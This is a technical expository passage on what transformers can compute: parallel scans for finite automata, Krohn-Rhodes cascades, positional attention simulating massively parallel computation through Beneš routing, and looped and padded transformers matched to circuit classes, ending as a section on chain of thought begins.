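Pointer doubling composes one function with itself. The same shortcut works when the steps apply different functions, as in a finite automaton. An automaton has a finite set Q of states and reads its input one symbol at a time. Each symbol σ moves it from its current state q to a new state δ(q, σ). Automata can match regular expressions, count modulo some number, or track a piece on a small board. Reading T symbols takes T steps, and each step depends on the state left by the previous one.

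Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, avoid this dependence by working with maps instead of states. Each symbol defines a map from every state to the state that follows it when that symbol is read, and composing two such maps doesn't require knowing the current state. Composition is associative, so the maps for neighbouring blocks of symbols can be grouped in any way, like the numbers in the tree of pairs.

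Suppose an automaton with states 1, 2 and 3 reads the input r s r r. The symbol r moves state 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and the symbol s swaps states 1 and 2. We can write each symbol's map as a list of where states 1, 2 and 3 go, so r is [2, 3, 1] and s is [2, 1, 3].

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | r | s | r | r |
| Its own map | [2, 3, 1] | [2, 1, 3] | [2, 3, 1] | [2, 3, 1] |
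| After looking back 1 position | [2, 3, 1] | [1, 3, 2] | [3, 2, 1] | [3, 1, 2] |
| After looking back 2 positions | [2, 3, 1] | [1, 3, 2] | [2, 1, 3] | [3, 2, 1] |
| State, starting from 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the first layer, each position composes its map with that of its left neighbour. At position 2, for example, r takes state 1 to 2 and s takes it back to 1, so the new list begins with 1. In the second layer, each position composes its new map with the one two places to the left, so the map at position 4 covers all four symbols. A position with nothing that far to its left keeps its map. The first entry in each list is now the state reached from state 1, and these entries are 2, 1, 2, 3, the same states that a step-by-step run would visit.

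This is a parallel scan, in a form that Hillis and Steele described in 1986. Layer l looks back $2^{l-1}$ positions, so ⌈log₂ T⌉ layers cover T symbols. Unlike the pointers of the k-hop task, these distances do not depend on the input. When positions are represented as points on a circle, looking back a fixed distance means rotating by a fixed angle. This rotation is linear, so a layer's key matrix can include it.

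Theorem 1 of Liu and colleagues gives the full cost: ⌈log₂ T⌉ layers, two heads, and a width of 2|Q| + 2. One head copies the token's own map and the other fetches its partner's. A perceptron then composes them, and unlike the arbitrary local functions in the MPC simulation, this is a small ReLU network that they write out in full. If g is the earlier map and f the later one, it computes

$$f(g(q)) = \sum_{q' \in Q} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f(q') + |Q|\cdot \mathbf{1}[g(q)=q'] - |Q|\big).$$

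The indicator is 1 only for the state q′ that g reaches. For that state, the two |Q| terms cancel and leave f(q′). For every other state, f(q′) is at most |Q|, so the bracket is at most zero and ReLU sets it to zero. Recognising the states and multiplying takes a number of hidden units proportional to |Q|².

The number of states limits this method because the network's width grows with it. Every algorithm with bounded memory is a finite automaton, but 20 bits of memory give about a million states and require a width of about two million. Describing the problem differently can sometimes reduce the number of states. A Rubik's Cube has about 43 quintillion configurations, but a face turn only permutes the 48 stickers that can move. With the 48 sticker positions as states, a network of width 98 can scan a thousand turns in ten layers, and the final map records where every sticker ends up.

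### Counters, memories and Krohn-Rhodes decomposition

For some automata even log T layers are more than necessary. Counting modulo a fixed number takes a single layer: the averaging trick gives the sum of the symbols so far, and the perceptron also finds the remainder. The causal mask complicates this a little, because token t averages over t symbols and the divisor changes from one position to the next. Liu and colleagues add a dummy token that absorbs just enough attention at each position to leave every real token a weight of 1/(2T). The perceptron stores the remainder for every possible sum, so its width grows in proportion to T. (Trained networks that count in this way tend to fail on totals they rarely saw in training.)

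A memory unit also takes one layer. Its state is the value set by the most recent symbol that writes to it. The attention score rises slightly with position and is much lower for symbols that write nothing, so each token attends to the latest write.

More complicated automata combine these two parts. Liu and colleagues give the example of a car on a circular track that can advance or reverse its direction. Suppose the track has five places, numbered 0 to 4, and the car starts at 0 facing forwards. Its instructions are to advance 2, reverse, advance 1, advance 3, reverse and advance 4. Adding up the advances gives the wrong place because some are made in reverse. The direction at each moment depends only on whether the number of reversals so far is even or odd, which a counter modulo 2 can work out for all moments at once. The perceptron then changes the sign of every advance made in reverse,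 which gives +2, −1, −3 and +4. A counter modulo 5 adds these to get 2, the car's final place.

Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that a cascade of simple parts can imitate any finite automaton. Each part reads the input symbol and the states of the parts before it, as the car's position counter reads the direction. The parts are memory units and simple groups, which are sets of permutations that do not break down further. Liu and colleagues liken the theorem to the factorisation of whole numbers into primes. An automaton is solvable if every group in its decomposition is a counter modulo a prime.

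For solvable automata, the cascade becomes a transformer whose depth depends on the number of states but not on T. The depth can still be large. The general bound is 3|Q|² log₂|Q| + 7|Q| layers, which is 124 for four states, and a scan needs that many only for inputs of around 2¹²⁴ symbols. The cascade may also have as many as $2^{|Q|}$ parts, which the network has to hold side by side. Particular automata can need far fewer layers, such as the car, which takes four on an input of any length.

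The decomposition misses some shortcuts. One is for tracking a piece that moves left or right along a line of places and stays put when a move would take it past an end. Liu and colleagues do this in two layers, however long the line is, provided the perceptron can take a maximum over many numbers in one step. The first layer adds up the moves as if the line had no ends. With places 0, 1 and 2, a start at 0, and the moves right, right, right, left, the sums are 1, 2, 3 and 2. The second layer goes back from the last sum until it has covered three different sums, as many as there are places. The piece must have been at an end during this stretch, and it was at one when the sum last reached the stretch's maximum or minimum, whichever came later. Here the maximum, 3, came later, so the piece was then at the right end, place 2. The sum has fallen by 1 since, so the piece is now at place 1.

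### Why five objects resist

The car's moves do not commute. The commutator of two moves a and b is the result of doing a, then b, then undoing a, then undoing b. If order made no difference, it would leave the car where it was. Any reversals in this sequence cancel, so a commutator can only shift the car along the track. Shifts commute with each other, so commutators of commutators do nothing. Order therefore stops mattering after two stages of taking commutators, compared with three for permutations of four objects, and a counter can handle each of the car's two stages.

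With five objects, the process never ends. Let a send the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in 2 to 4, and the one in 4 to 1. Let b do the same with places 1, 3 and 5. Performing a, then b, then undoing a, then undoing b sends 1 to 5, 5 to 4, and 4 to 1, which is another cycle of three. Such cycles generate all 60 even permutations of five objects, so taking commutators leaves a problem as hard as the original. Among four objects, two different sets of three always share two members, and the commutator of cycles on those sets is only a pair of swaps.

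Barrington showed in 1986 that sequences of such permutations can carry out logical operations. Suppose the sequence includes a and its undoing only if a bit x is true, and b and its undoing only if a bit y is true. Everything cancels unless both bits are true, in which case a cycle of three remains, so the four permutations compute "x and y". Repeating this construction makes the sequence four times as long for each layer of a circuit, so a circuit of depth d becomes a list of about 4^d permutations, a number that is polynomial in n when d is proportional to log n. Composing permutations of five objects is therefore as hard as any problem in NC1. Liu and colleagues conclude that no transformer of constant depth, polynomial width and logarithmic precision can compose them for all lengths unless TC0 equals NC1.

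The smallest non-solvable automaton has five states, and its symbols generate every even permutation of them. Every automaton with four states or fewer is solvable. "Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" gives the minimum as 60 states, but that counts each even permutation as a separate state. The scan works equally well for solvable and non-solvable automata. It composes a million permutations of five objects in 20 layers of width 12.

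### What the general construction would have cost

The MPC simulation covers both tasks, but with a much greater width. For the k-hop task, the machines can find all the pointers by sorting, which takes a constant number of rounds. Each doubling then takes two rounds, because the machine for position i must send a request to the machine for p(i) and receive that machine's pointer in reply. For k = 1,024, the doublings take 20 rounds, so with sorting included the simulation uses more than 20 layers. With a million tokens and four words per machine, each layer has a width of about 5,000, ignoring constant factors, and the attention is not causally masked. Pointer doubling without the simulation takes 12 causally masked layers, with a few numbers per token.

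Part of the saving comes from attention, which lets a token specify a position in its query and read the answer in the same layer, without a separate request. The rest comes from the task, in which each token reads from a single source. Messages therefore don't get mixed together, and the copies and slots that took up most of the width are unnecessary.

For automata, the general construction needs fewer layers than the scan. With four words per machine, composing a million permutations takes ten rounds, the same as adding a million numbers, so the transformer has 11 layers instead of the scan's 20, but a width of about 5,000 instead of 12. If the local memory grows like $n^{\delta}$, the number of rounds stays constant as the input grows, even for permutations of five objects. This does not contradict the conclusion drawn from Barrington's theorem, because the MPC simulation allows any function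 at each token, and one such function can compose $n^{\delta}$ permutations in one step. A perceptron of constant depth and polynomial size can't do that unless TC0 equals NC1. The scan needs more layers because its perceptrons compose only two maps at a time, and Liu and colleagues also count the resources needed for that composition.

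## When the communication pattern is fixed in advance

A parallel scan sends messages along the same routes for every input, while in pointer doubling the routes depend on the tokens. *New lower bounds for Massively Parallel Computation from query complexity* (2020) describes such input-dependent communication as one of the central features of the MPC model.

Many parallel algorithms don't need routes that depend on the data. The tree of pairs adds the same neighbours whatever their values, and can find a minimum along the same routes. In odd-even transposition sort, too, the values determine which number each machine keeps but not which machines exchange numbers. In the first round machines 1 and 2 compare their numbers, as do machines 3 and 4, and the machine on the left of each pair keeps the smaller number. In the second round machines 2 and 3 do the same, and the two kinds of round then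 alternate. The list 4, 3, 2, 1 becomes 3, 4, 1, 2, then 3, 1, 4, 2, then 1, 3, 2, 4 and finally 1, 2, 3, 4.

Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues (2024), in *Positional Attention*, restrict a transformer to fixed routes and work out what this costs.

### Attention by position alone

Let row i of the matrix X hold the vector of token i, and let row i of P hold a fixed code for position i. The weights of standard and positional attention are

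$$A_{\text{standard}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big((XW_Q)(XW_K)^{\top}\big), \qquad A_{\text{positional}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big((PW_Q)(PW_K)^{\top}\big).$$

Both kinds of attention take their values from X. P is the same in every layer, but each head has its own $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so the attention pattern can differ from layer to layer. After training, every positional attention matrix is constant, and the data affect only the values it combines.

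Theorem 5.1 of Back de Luca and colleagues concerns MPC protocols that run for R rounds on N machines with s words of memory each. For every such protocol, there is a positional transformer with

$$L = 2R\lceil \log_2 N\rceil \text{ layers}, \qquad H = 2s \text{ heads per layer}, \qquad N+1 \text{ tokens}$$

that approximates the protocol to any desired accuracy. The protocol's local functions have to be Borel measurable, a mild condition that practically every function of interest meets.

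A ten-round algorithm on 1,024 machines with eight words each therefore becomes a transformer with 2 × 10 × 10 = 200 layers and 16 heads. The general simulation with standard attention takes 11 layers, but its formula of $24\,s^4\ln n$ gives each token about 890,000 message slots if there is one token for each of the 8,192 words that these machines can hold. In the positional construction, each token carries 17 numbers from layer to layer, 16 for its memory and one to identify the machine.

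### Routing through a Beneš network

The proof uses an intermediate model called Parallel Computation with Oracle Communication (PCOC). It works like MPC, except that a timetable, called the oracle, fixes which machines, and which of their memory slots, each machine reads in each round. The formal definition allows the timetable to depend on both the input data and its length. A transformer with fixed weights needs a timetable that depends only on the length, and the proof constructs one.

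The routes come from a network that Václav Beneš studied in the 1960s for telephone switching. With eight machines numbered 0 to 7 in binary, each machine exchanges words with the machine whose number differs from its own in the first bit, then the second, the third, the second again and the first again, so its partners are 4, 2, 1, 2 and 4 places away. For N machines this takes 2 log₂ N − 1 exchanges, which the theorem rounds up to 2 log₂ N. Suppose machine 0 has a four-word message for machine 5.

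| Exchange | Distance to partner | Where the four words are afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| start | – | all on machine 0 |
| 1 | 4 | two each on 0 and 4 |
| 2 | 2 | one each on 0, 2, 4 and 6 |
| 3 | 1 | one each on 1, 3, 5 and 7 |
| 4 | 2 | two each on 1 and 5 |
| 5 | 4 | all on machine 5 |

In the first two exchanges, every machine splits each message in half, keeps one half and passes on the other. The last three exchanges bring the words of each message back together at its destination. If the destination is machine 5, which is 101 in binary, each word moves to a machine whose last bit is 1, then to one whose middle bit is also 0, and then to machine 5 itself, whose first bit is 1.

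No machine overflows during the exchanges. After the third exchange, for example, machine 1 holds a quarter of everything addressed to machines 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each of those four machines is sent at most s words, so machine 1 holds at most a quarter of 4s words, which is s.

Splitting and sorting still seem to need routes that depend on destinations. To avoid this in the first phase, each machine sorts its words by destination and passes on every second slot, which contains half of each message. In the second phase, each machine has 2s slots. It uses the first s for words that should stay and the other s for words that should move, with blanks in between. Its partner always reads the second half. This is why the theorem has 2s where MPC has s.

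The printed proof assumes that one machine sends another either nothing or at least N/2 words, because shorter messages have too few words to split. With 1,024 machines the minimum is 512 words, but each machine in the worked case holds only eight. Padding shorter messages to the minimum does not help much. If a machine sends single words to eight others, the padded messages take up 4,096 words, half of what the whole cluster can hold. Back de Luca and colleagues state that a more complicated proof removes the assumption, but they do not print it, so the figure of 200 layers for s = 8 depends on that statement.

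A Beneš network can deliver any permutation of single words, but the right choice at each exchange depends on the whole permutation, and each machine has only the destinations of its own words. Splitting messages evenly removes the need to know the whole permutation. For short messages, sorting them by destination with a fixed sorting network is safer. *Simulations between Massively Parallel Computing and Distributed Computing* (Schneider and Werthmann, 2025) uses such a network to give any MPC algorithm an input-independent communication pattern, with a multiplicative overhead polynomial in log n. Batcher's sorting network takes 55 exchanges for 1,024 machines, so ten MPC rounds would need at least 550 layers.

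### From the timetable to a transformer

One positional layer can carry out one PCOC round, using one head per memory slot. Each position code is a row of the identity matrix, the key matrix is also the identity, and the query matrix is the table of routes, with a score of T where a route exists and −T elsewhere. An error of at most ε in each attention weight requires $T \ge \tfrac12\ln(n/\varepsilon)$. For 1,025 tokens and an error of one in a million, T = 10.4 is enough.

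Each receiver reads from exactly one source per head, so this simulation does not need the packets and spare copies used in the general one. The extra token receives words that have no destination.

Each route table has about 1.05 million entries, and 200 layers of 16 heads have 3,200 tables, for a total of 3.4 billion entries. An arbitrary timetable may need all of these, but the Beneš routes need far fewer. If ten entries of +1 or −1 encode a position in binary, a query with the sign of one entry flipped scores highest with the right partner, so a ten-by-ten matrix can replace the table. One head can also carry all the words from one partner, which reduces the number of heads per layer from 16 to two.

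All tokens in a layer share the perceptron that does the local computation, so it has to simulate all 1,024 machines, using the machine's number to select the right one. The proof relies on universal approximation theorems, which state that a large enough perceptron can come close to any function of this kind. These theorems give no useful bound on the size required. Eight 13-bit words can take about 2 × 10³¹ combinations of values, and an arbitrary function may give a different output for each. Where a function of real numbers jumps, the approximation may also fail on a small set of inputs, so the guarantee is weaker than that of an exact simulation theorem, which holds for every input. This last problem disappears for words from a finite alphabet.

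### Whether the logarithm is necessary

Cryptographers have studied fixed routes because someone who watches encrypted traffic in a data centre can learn about the data from which machines exchange messages. *MPC for MPC* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2020) shows that any R-round protocol whose local memory s is a fixed power of the input size has a version with an input-independent communication pattern that takes O(R) rounds and O(s) local memory. This version makes random choices and fails with probability at most $\exp(-\Omega(\sqrt{s}))$. Since one positional layer can carry out one round with fixed routes, the result suggests that O(R) layers are enough for these protocols, although a transformer with fixed weights would need some substitute for the random choices.

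In *Communication-Oblivious Permutation and Sorting*, Dong, Wang and Yi (2026) give a deterministic method for rearranging items so that every machine ends up with equally many. It takes a constant number of rounds when the number of machines is well below the cube root of the number of items. Fixing the pattern nearly doubles the traffic, from about n words to (2 − 2/p)n for p machines, and they prove that this is optimal up to smaller terms.

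The logarithm does seem unavoidable when memories are very small. Dong and colleagues find that deterministic methods communicate on the order of n log n words when n machines have constant memory and move items intact. Only about n words can move per round, so these methods need at least on the order of log n rounds.

The printed Beneš proof requires s ≥ N/2. Because N machines with s words each must hold the whole input, s is then at least about the square root of the input size. Chan and colleagues need only a constant factor when memories are that large, so the logarithm is probably avoidable in the cases the proof covers. The proof has a gap for small memories, where something like the logarithm is needed.

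Positional transformers can simulate MPC, and MPC can simulate standard transformers, so positional transformers can simulate standard ones. Simulating a standard transformer with N tokens and L layers this way uses a positional transformer with O(N²) tokens and O(L log N) layers. Back de Luca and colleagues regard the quadratic token count as a by-product of the method, and particular tasks may need far fewer tokens.

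### Finding a minimum both ways

Standard attention can approximate the minimum of a list in a single layer by giving each number x the score −λx for some large λ. With λ = 10, the list 1, 1.1, 2 gives 1.027 instead of 1, because 1.1 still gets 27 per cent of the weight. A larger λ brings the result closer to 1.

Positional attention cannot favour a number for being small. It has to use the tree of pairs, with two heads per layer to fetch the two numbers and a perceptron with four hidden units to compare them:

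$$\min(a,b) = \tfrac12\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)\big).$$

For 3 and 5 this is ½(8 − 0 − 0 − 2) = 3. Eight numbers take three layers, and a million take 20. The answer is exact however close together the numbers are, apart from the effect of the tiny weights that softmax leaves on other positions. Standard attention needs large query and key weights to be precise, while positional attention needs more layers. Weight size and depth both appear in bounds on how much training data a network needs.

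### What the generalization bound covers

The risk of a network is its expected loss on a new input, and its empirical risk is its average loss on M training samples. Theorem 6.1 of Back de Luca and colleagues bounds the difference for positional transformers with a single number as output. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

$$|\text{risk}-\text{empirical risk}| \le \tilde O\left(\frac{G^{cL}B_{2,1}\sqrt{\log(HdMn)}+\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{M}}\right), \qquad G = HL_\sigma B_2.$$

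Here $B_2 \ge 1$ limits how far the value and perceptron matrices can stretch a vector, $B_{2,1}$ limits the summed lengths of the columns of the weight matrices, and $L_\sigma$ is the maximum slope of the activation function, which is 1 for ReLU. The dimension d is that of the largest vector, and c is an unspecified constant.

With standard attention, the bound would have an additional factor $B_{QK}^{O(L)}$, where $B_{QK}$ limits how much the combined query and key matrix can stretch a vector. This is because a small change in one layer's output shifts the next layer's attention weights, and these shifts compound with depth. Larger query and key weights make the shifts larger. Positional weights do not depend on the data, so their norm enters the bound only once, through $B_{2,1}$.

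The remaining factor, $G^{cL}$, still grows exponentially with depth. With the depth from Theorem 5.1, and N a power of two, it becomes

$$G^{\,2cR\log_2 N} = N^{\,2cR\log_2 G}.$$

For fixed R and H and bounded norms, this is a polynomial in N of very high degree. Take ten rounds, 16 heads, the smallest permitted value $B_2 = 1$, and c = ½, which is what the heads alone contribute in the proof. The factor is then N⁴⁰, or about 10¹²⁰ for 1,024 machines. The required number of samples grows with the square of this factor, to about 10²⁴¹, and each doubling of N multiplies it by about 10²⁴. If every layer normalises its output, H drops out of the exponent, but $B_2$ remains, and Theorem 5.1 does not bound the norms of its perceptrons. This is only an upper bound on the samples needed, and small networks learn from far fewer.

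Back de Luca and colleagues conclude that positional transformers learn algorithmic computations through empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the network in the class with the lowest average loss on the training data. Theorem 5.1 shows that a large enough class contains a network whose loss is close to zero. Theorem 6.1 shows that a network with low training loss also has low loss on new inputs once M is large enough. Neither theorem provides a way to find that network. Gradient descent may end at weights with a high training loss, in which case Theorem 6.1 implies only that the loss on new inputs will be similarly high.

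*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives guarantees for trained networks, using neural tangent kernel theory, which describes the gradient training of extremely wide networks. To run algorithms such as breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford, it trains a set of perceptrons to execute local instructions and then applies the same set at every node of a graph. But the perceptrons are trained on the individual steps, so they don't have to learn the algorithm from inputs and final answers.

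### Experiments on numbers

Back de Luca and colleagues trained both kinds of transformer from inputs and final answers on five tasks: cumulative sums, cumulative minima, cumulative medians, sorting, and the largest sum of any contiguous stretch of the list so far. In the main experiments, each list had eight numbers between −2 and 2. The networks had four layers, two heads per layer and 64 numbers per token, so one token could hold the entire list. With 5,000 to 50,000 samples, the loss on new lists from the training range fell steadily for both architectures on all five tasks.

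They then tested the networks on values up to ten times larger. The table gives the median squared error for three of the tasks, divided by the scale factor. For the last column, they retrained only the value matrices, for 20 passes over data from the larger range.

| Task | Attention | Training range | Ten times the range | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | positional | 0.000006 | 0.0013 | 0.000013 |
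| Cumulative sum | standard | 0.000005 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| Cumulative minimum | positional | 0.000010 | 0.00039 | 0.000022 |
| Cumulative minimum | standard | 0.000002 | 0.14 | 0.040 |
| Sorting | positional | 0.00012 | 0.00074 | 0.00012 |
| Sorting | standard | 0.00091 | 0.52 | 0.069 |

Within the training range, neither architecture was consistently better, but on larger values positional attention did better by a factor of several hundred. The advantage remained in tests with lists of up to 32 numbers, with other position codes, and against smaller standard networks. On a stricter measure, which requires every number in the output to be nearly right, the accuracy of positional networks also dropped quickly as the values grew, though it stayed well above that of standard networks.

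Back de Luca and colleagues attribute the difference to algorithmic alignment, the idea that a network generalises better when its structure resembles an algorithm for the task. The formulas give a more specific explanation. In each of the five tasks, doubling every number in the list doubles the correct answer. A positional transformer with ReLU perceptrons and no bias terms has the same property, because its attention weights stay the same and everything else scales in proportion. Every test list is a scaled-up copy of a list in the training range, so such a network needs to learn almost nothing extra to generalise to the test lists. The trained networks had the property only approximately, since the error for sums still grew about 200-fold. In a standard transformer, larger values change the attention scores, and in the trained sorting network even doubling the values visibly rearranged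 the attention weights in the deeper layers. The experiments are therefore good evidence that fixed routes help with larger numbers, but weaker evidence that the networks had learned parallel algorithms. They do not test inputs longer than those in training, because the fixed position codes rule out such inputs.

Positional attention also did better when the input mixed text and numbers. Each input was a list of labelled values, and one task was to find the smallest value among four named categories. On new labels and larger values, positional transformers had lower errors than both standard transformers and a fine-tuned GPT-2 large.

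### The k-hop task

But positional transformers generally did worse than standard transformers on the k-hop task, in which the routes depend on the data. Back de Luca and colleagues used strings of length 30 over five letters, with up to three hops. Standard transformers reached almost zero loss with three layers, one fewer than pointer doubling uses. Positional transformers needed many more layers and more data to approach that loss.

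Both architectures failed on strings made of five letters that never occurred in training. This is a severe test because the networks had no chance to learn to read or produce those letters.

Theorem 5.1 covers the k-hop task, since an MPC protocol can solve it. Back de Luca and colleagues suspect that suitable weights exist but are hard to find in training because of the changing routes. Their experiments cannot confirm this, because the networks in the sample-size experiment had only eight layers. The theorem uses ten layers to simulate one MPC round with 30 machines, and following three hops takes several rounds. The networks may have failed because training did not find a solution, or because eight layers with small perceptrons were not enough to solve the task.

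## Reusing layers, adding blank tokens and writing out steps

A trained network has a fixed number of layers, but pointer doubling needs another layer each time the number of hops doubles. The same weights can do more computation in three ways. Looping runs the layers repeatedly, padding appends blank tokens to the input, and chain of thought lets the model write tokens and read them back before it answers.

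### Running the same layers again

Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, write a basic looped transformer as

$$h_0 = P(x), \qquad h_{r+1} = F(h_r) \;\text{ for } r = 0,\dots,R-1, \qquad \hat y = G(h_R).$$

P and G are optional layers before and after the loop. F is a block of layers that uses the same weights in all R passes. If F has four layers and R is 20, the loop applies 80 layers but stores weights for only four. R may grow with the length of the input, so the model can run more steps on longer inputs without adding weights.

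Early constructions used the loop to run an algorithm step by step. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), Giannou and colleagues put a program, its data and a program counter into the input, and each pass through a 13-layer block executes one instruction. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2024) used a similar construction for graph algorithms such as breadth-first search and Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, with extra attention heads that read the graph. In both cases the number of weights does not depend on the size of the problem, but the number of passes grows with the running time of a sequential algorithm.

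Parallel algorithms need far fewer passes. The scan for automata takes about log n layers, but their weights differ because each layer looks back a different distance. Pointer doubling can make the same weights work in every layer. Token i starts with a pointer to token i − 1. In each pass it fetches the map and the pointer of the token it points to, so its own pointer moves to i − 2, then i − 4, then i − 8.

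William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that O(log n) passes are enough to recognise every regular language (every set of strings that a finite automaton accepts). They also showed that O(log n) passes, together with about n³ blank tokens, are enough to decide whether a directed graph has a path from one vertex to another.

### Blank tokens as gates

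Looping adds steps but doesn't add space for more parallel computations. With n tokens, each attention head computes n² scores per layer, which is too few for a task that calls for n³ separate small computations. Padding the input with blank tokens makes space for more of them. The blank tokens are all there from the start, so the network processes them at the same time and needs no extra steps.

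In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) give every gate and every wire of a circuit its own blank token. The positional encodings record which gates each wire connects. One transformer layer copies the gates' values onto the wires, and the next combines the values on each gate's incoming wires. A circuit of depth D therefore takes 2D layers.

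Parity has a circuit of this kind with two layers of threshold gates. Gate j tests whether the input contains at least j ones and outputs $t_j$, which is 1 or 0. The alternating sum $t_1 - t_2 + t_3 - \dots$ is then 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. For the input 10110, which has three ones, it is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. (The small networks that London and Kanade trained with blank tokens learned parity only when the training data also included the correct values of $t_j$.)

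Constant-depth transformers with polynomially many blank tokens compute exactly TC0 when each number has about log n bits. If each number has only a constant number of bits, they compute exactly AC0, which does not contain parity. AC0 is the class of problems solved by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates but no majority gates.

The word "strictly" in the title applies only to constant precision. A fixed-depth transformer without padding corresponds to circuits of size $n^k$ for some fixed k, and AC0 contains problems that need larger circuits. This argument works when the weights can be chosen freely for each input length. For uniform families, London and Kanade have to fix the depth and allow $2^{(\log n)^c}$ blank tokens, which is more than any polynomial. For logarithmic precision, they prove no separation. Simulating attention takes at least n² wires, while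 the best known lower bounds for TC0 circuits are only slightly above n wires.

Padding also does not replace depth. At constant precision, for every depth l there is a greater depth m at which padded transformers can solve problems that padded transformers with l layers cannot.

### One set of weights for every length

London and Kanade's positional encodings specify a different circuit for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, obtain TC0 with a single set of weights, using a logical description of TC0. Every problem in FO-uniform TC0, a strictly uniform version of the class, corresponds to a formula about positions in the input. The formula may use the quantifiers "for some position", "for every position" and "for most pairs of positions".

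A network can use blank tokens to test the statement "for most pairs of positions i and j, the symbols at i and j differ". The input a b b has nine pairs, so the network uses nine blank tokens, one for each. The token for (1, 2) looks up the symbols at positions 1 and 2, which are a and b, and stores a 1 because they differ. The tokens for (1, 3), (2, 1) and (3, 1) also store a 1, and the other five store a 0. An attention head then averages the nine values to get 4/9, which is less than one half, so the statement is false.

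On an input of n tokens, a formula with k variables needs about $n^k$ blank tokens, one for each combination of k positions. With 1,000 input tokens, a formula with two variables needs about a million blanks, and one with three needs about a billion. The number of layers depends only on how deeply the formula nests its parts, so it stays constant as the input grows.

Conversely, a padded transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC0. Each layer multiplies and compares short numbers and adds up polynomially many of them, and constant-depth circuits with majority gates can do all of this.

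### A loop as a layer of the circuit

For d ≥ 1, let $\text{TC}^d$ be the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits with majority gates solve in depth $O((\log n)^d)$. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that transformers with polynomial padding and $O((\log n)^d)$ loops recognise exactly the problems in L-uniform $\text{TC}^d$.

One direction follows from the fixed-depth result. A constant-depth circuit can simulate one pass through the block, so a stack of $(\log n)^d$ copies of that circuit simulates the whole loop. The copies are identical, so a machine with logarithmic memory can easily write out the full circuit.

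For the other direction, suppose first that the input contains a description of a circuit as well as the bits to run it on. Each gate has a token, and so does each of the gate's arguments. All gates start out as undefined. Every pass consists of two layers:

1. Each argument token fetches the current value of the gate it refers to.
2. Each gate token averages over its arguments, which gives the fraction that are true and the fraction that are undefined.

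If any argument is undefined, the gate stays undefined. Otherwise the gate compares the fraction of true arguments with a threshold. An OR gate outputs true if the fraction is more than 0, a majority gate if it is more than ½, and an AND gate if it is 1.

Merrill and Sabharwal's example of such a description is the circuit Majority(x₁, x₂ ∨ x₃, ¬x₃), which has six gates and six arguments. The table traces its evaluation on the input 0, 1, 0.

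| Gate | Arguments | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: x₁ | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: x₂ | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3: x₃ | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4: OR | gates 2 and 3 | undefined | 1 | 1 |
| 5: NOT | gate 3 | undefined | 1 | 1 |
| 6: Majority | gates 1, 4 and 5 | undefined | undefined | 1 |

In the third pass, two of the majority gate's three arguments are true, and ⅔ is more than ½, so it outputs true. The network tries to evaluate every gate in every pass, so it doesn't need to identify which gates are ready. The number of passes depends on the circuit's depth, not its size, so a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 20 takes about 20 passes.

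Most problems do not include a circuit in the input, so the network must construct one. Uniformity guarantees that a machine with logarithmic memory can produce the circuit from n alone, and the network can simulate this machine. The machine has only polynomially many possible configurations, which form the vertices of a directed graph whose edges are the machine's steps. Determining the machine's output is then a question about paths in this graph, which the network can answer in O(log n) loops. The network therefore reserves a block of blank tokens for each symbol of the circuit's description and computes all the symbols in parallel. Further loops then evaluate the circuit, whose gates the blank tokens now represent.

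The union of these classes over all d is NC, the problems that circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth can solve. NC is the usual formal definition of the efficiently parallelisable problems.

The relayed MPC simulation covers circuits of depth O(log² n) with O(log n) layers, but it allows an arbitrary function at each token. The padded networks instead use ordinary perceptrons of fixed size.

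### What grammars cost

"Polynomial padding" can mean a very large number of tokens. In *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (2026), Jerad, Svete and colleagues worked out the amount for context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as programming languages and much of natural language. A typical rule is that a sentence may consist of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. Applying the rules repeatedly produces a tree with the words as its leaves.

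A tree over n words can be nearly n levels deep, so working through it level by level could take about n passes. The parallel algorithm instead cuts the tree at a node that leaves parts of at most about half the size, cuts each part in the same way, and finishes after O(log n) rounds. Some parts have a hole, such as "The dog chased …", which is a sentence with a noun phrase missing. Four positions describe such a part (its own start and end, and those of the hole), so there are about n⁴ candidates, each with about n² possible places for the next cut. The right cuts aren't known in advance, so the network tries them all, which takes about n⁶ blank tokens.

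| Type of grammar | Blank tokens | Loops | Blanks for 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any context-free grammar | O(n⁶) | O(log n) | 64,000,000 |
| Unambiguous | O(n³) | O(log² n) | 8,000 |
| Unambiguous and linear | O(n²) | O(log n) | 400 |

A grammar is unambiguous if no string has two different trees, and linear if each rule produces at most one symbol that can be expanded further. The last column ignores constant factors.

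With 64 million tokens, standard attention computes about 4 × 10¹⁵ scores per head in each layer. The textbook sequential algorithms take O(n³) steps, or about 8,000 for 20 words. The general construction is therefore only of theoretical interest, but the constructions for unambiguous grammars could conceivably be used on short inputs.

### Writing steps out

In a chain of thought, the last layer's output becomes a new token, which the first layer reads in the next pass. Each pass can therefore depend on the result of the one before, and T written tokens give T sequential passes. A written token carries only as much information as one symbol of the vocabulary, but all later passes can read it.

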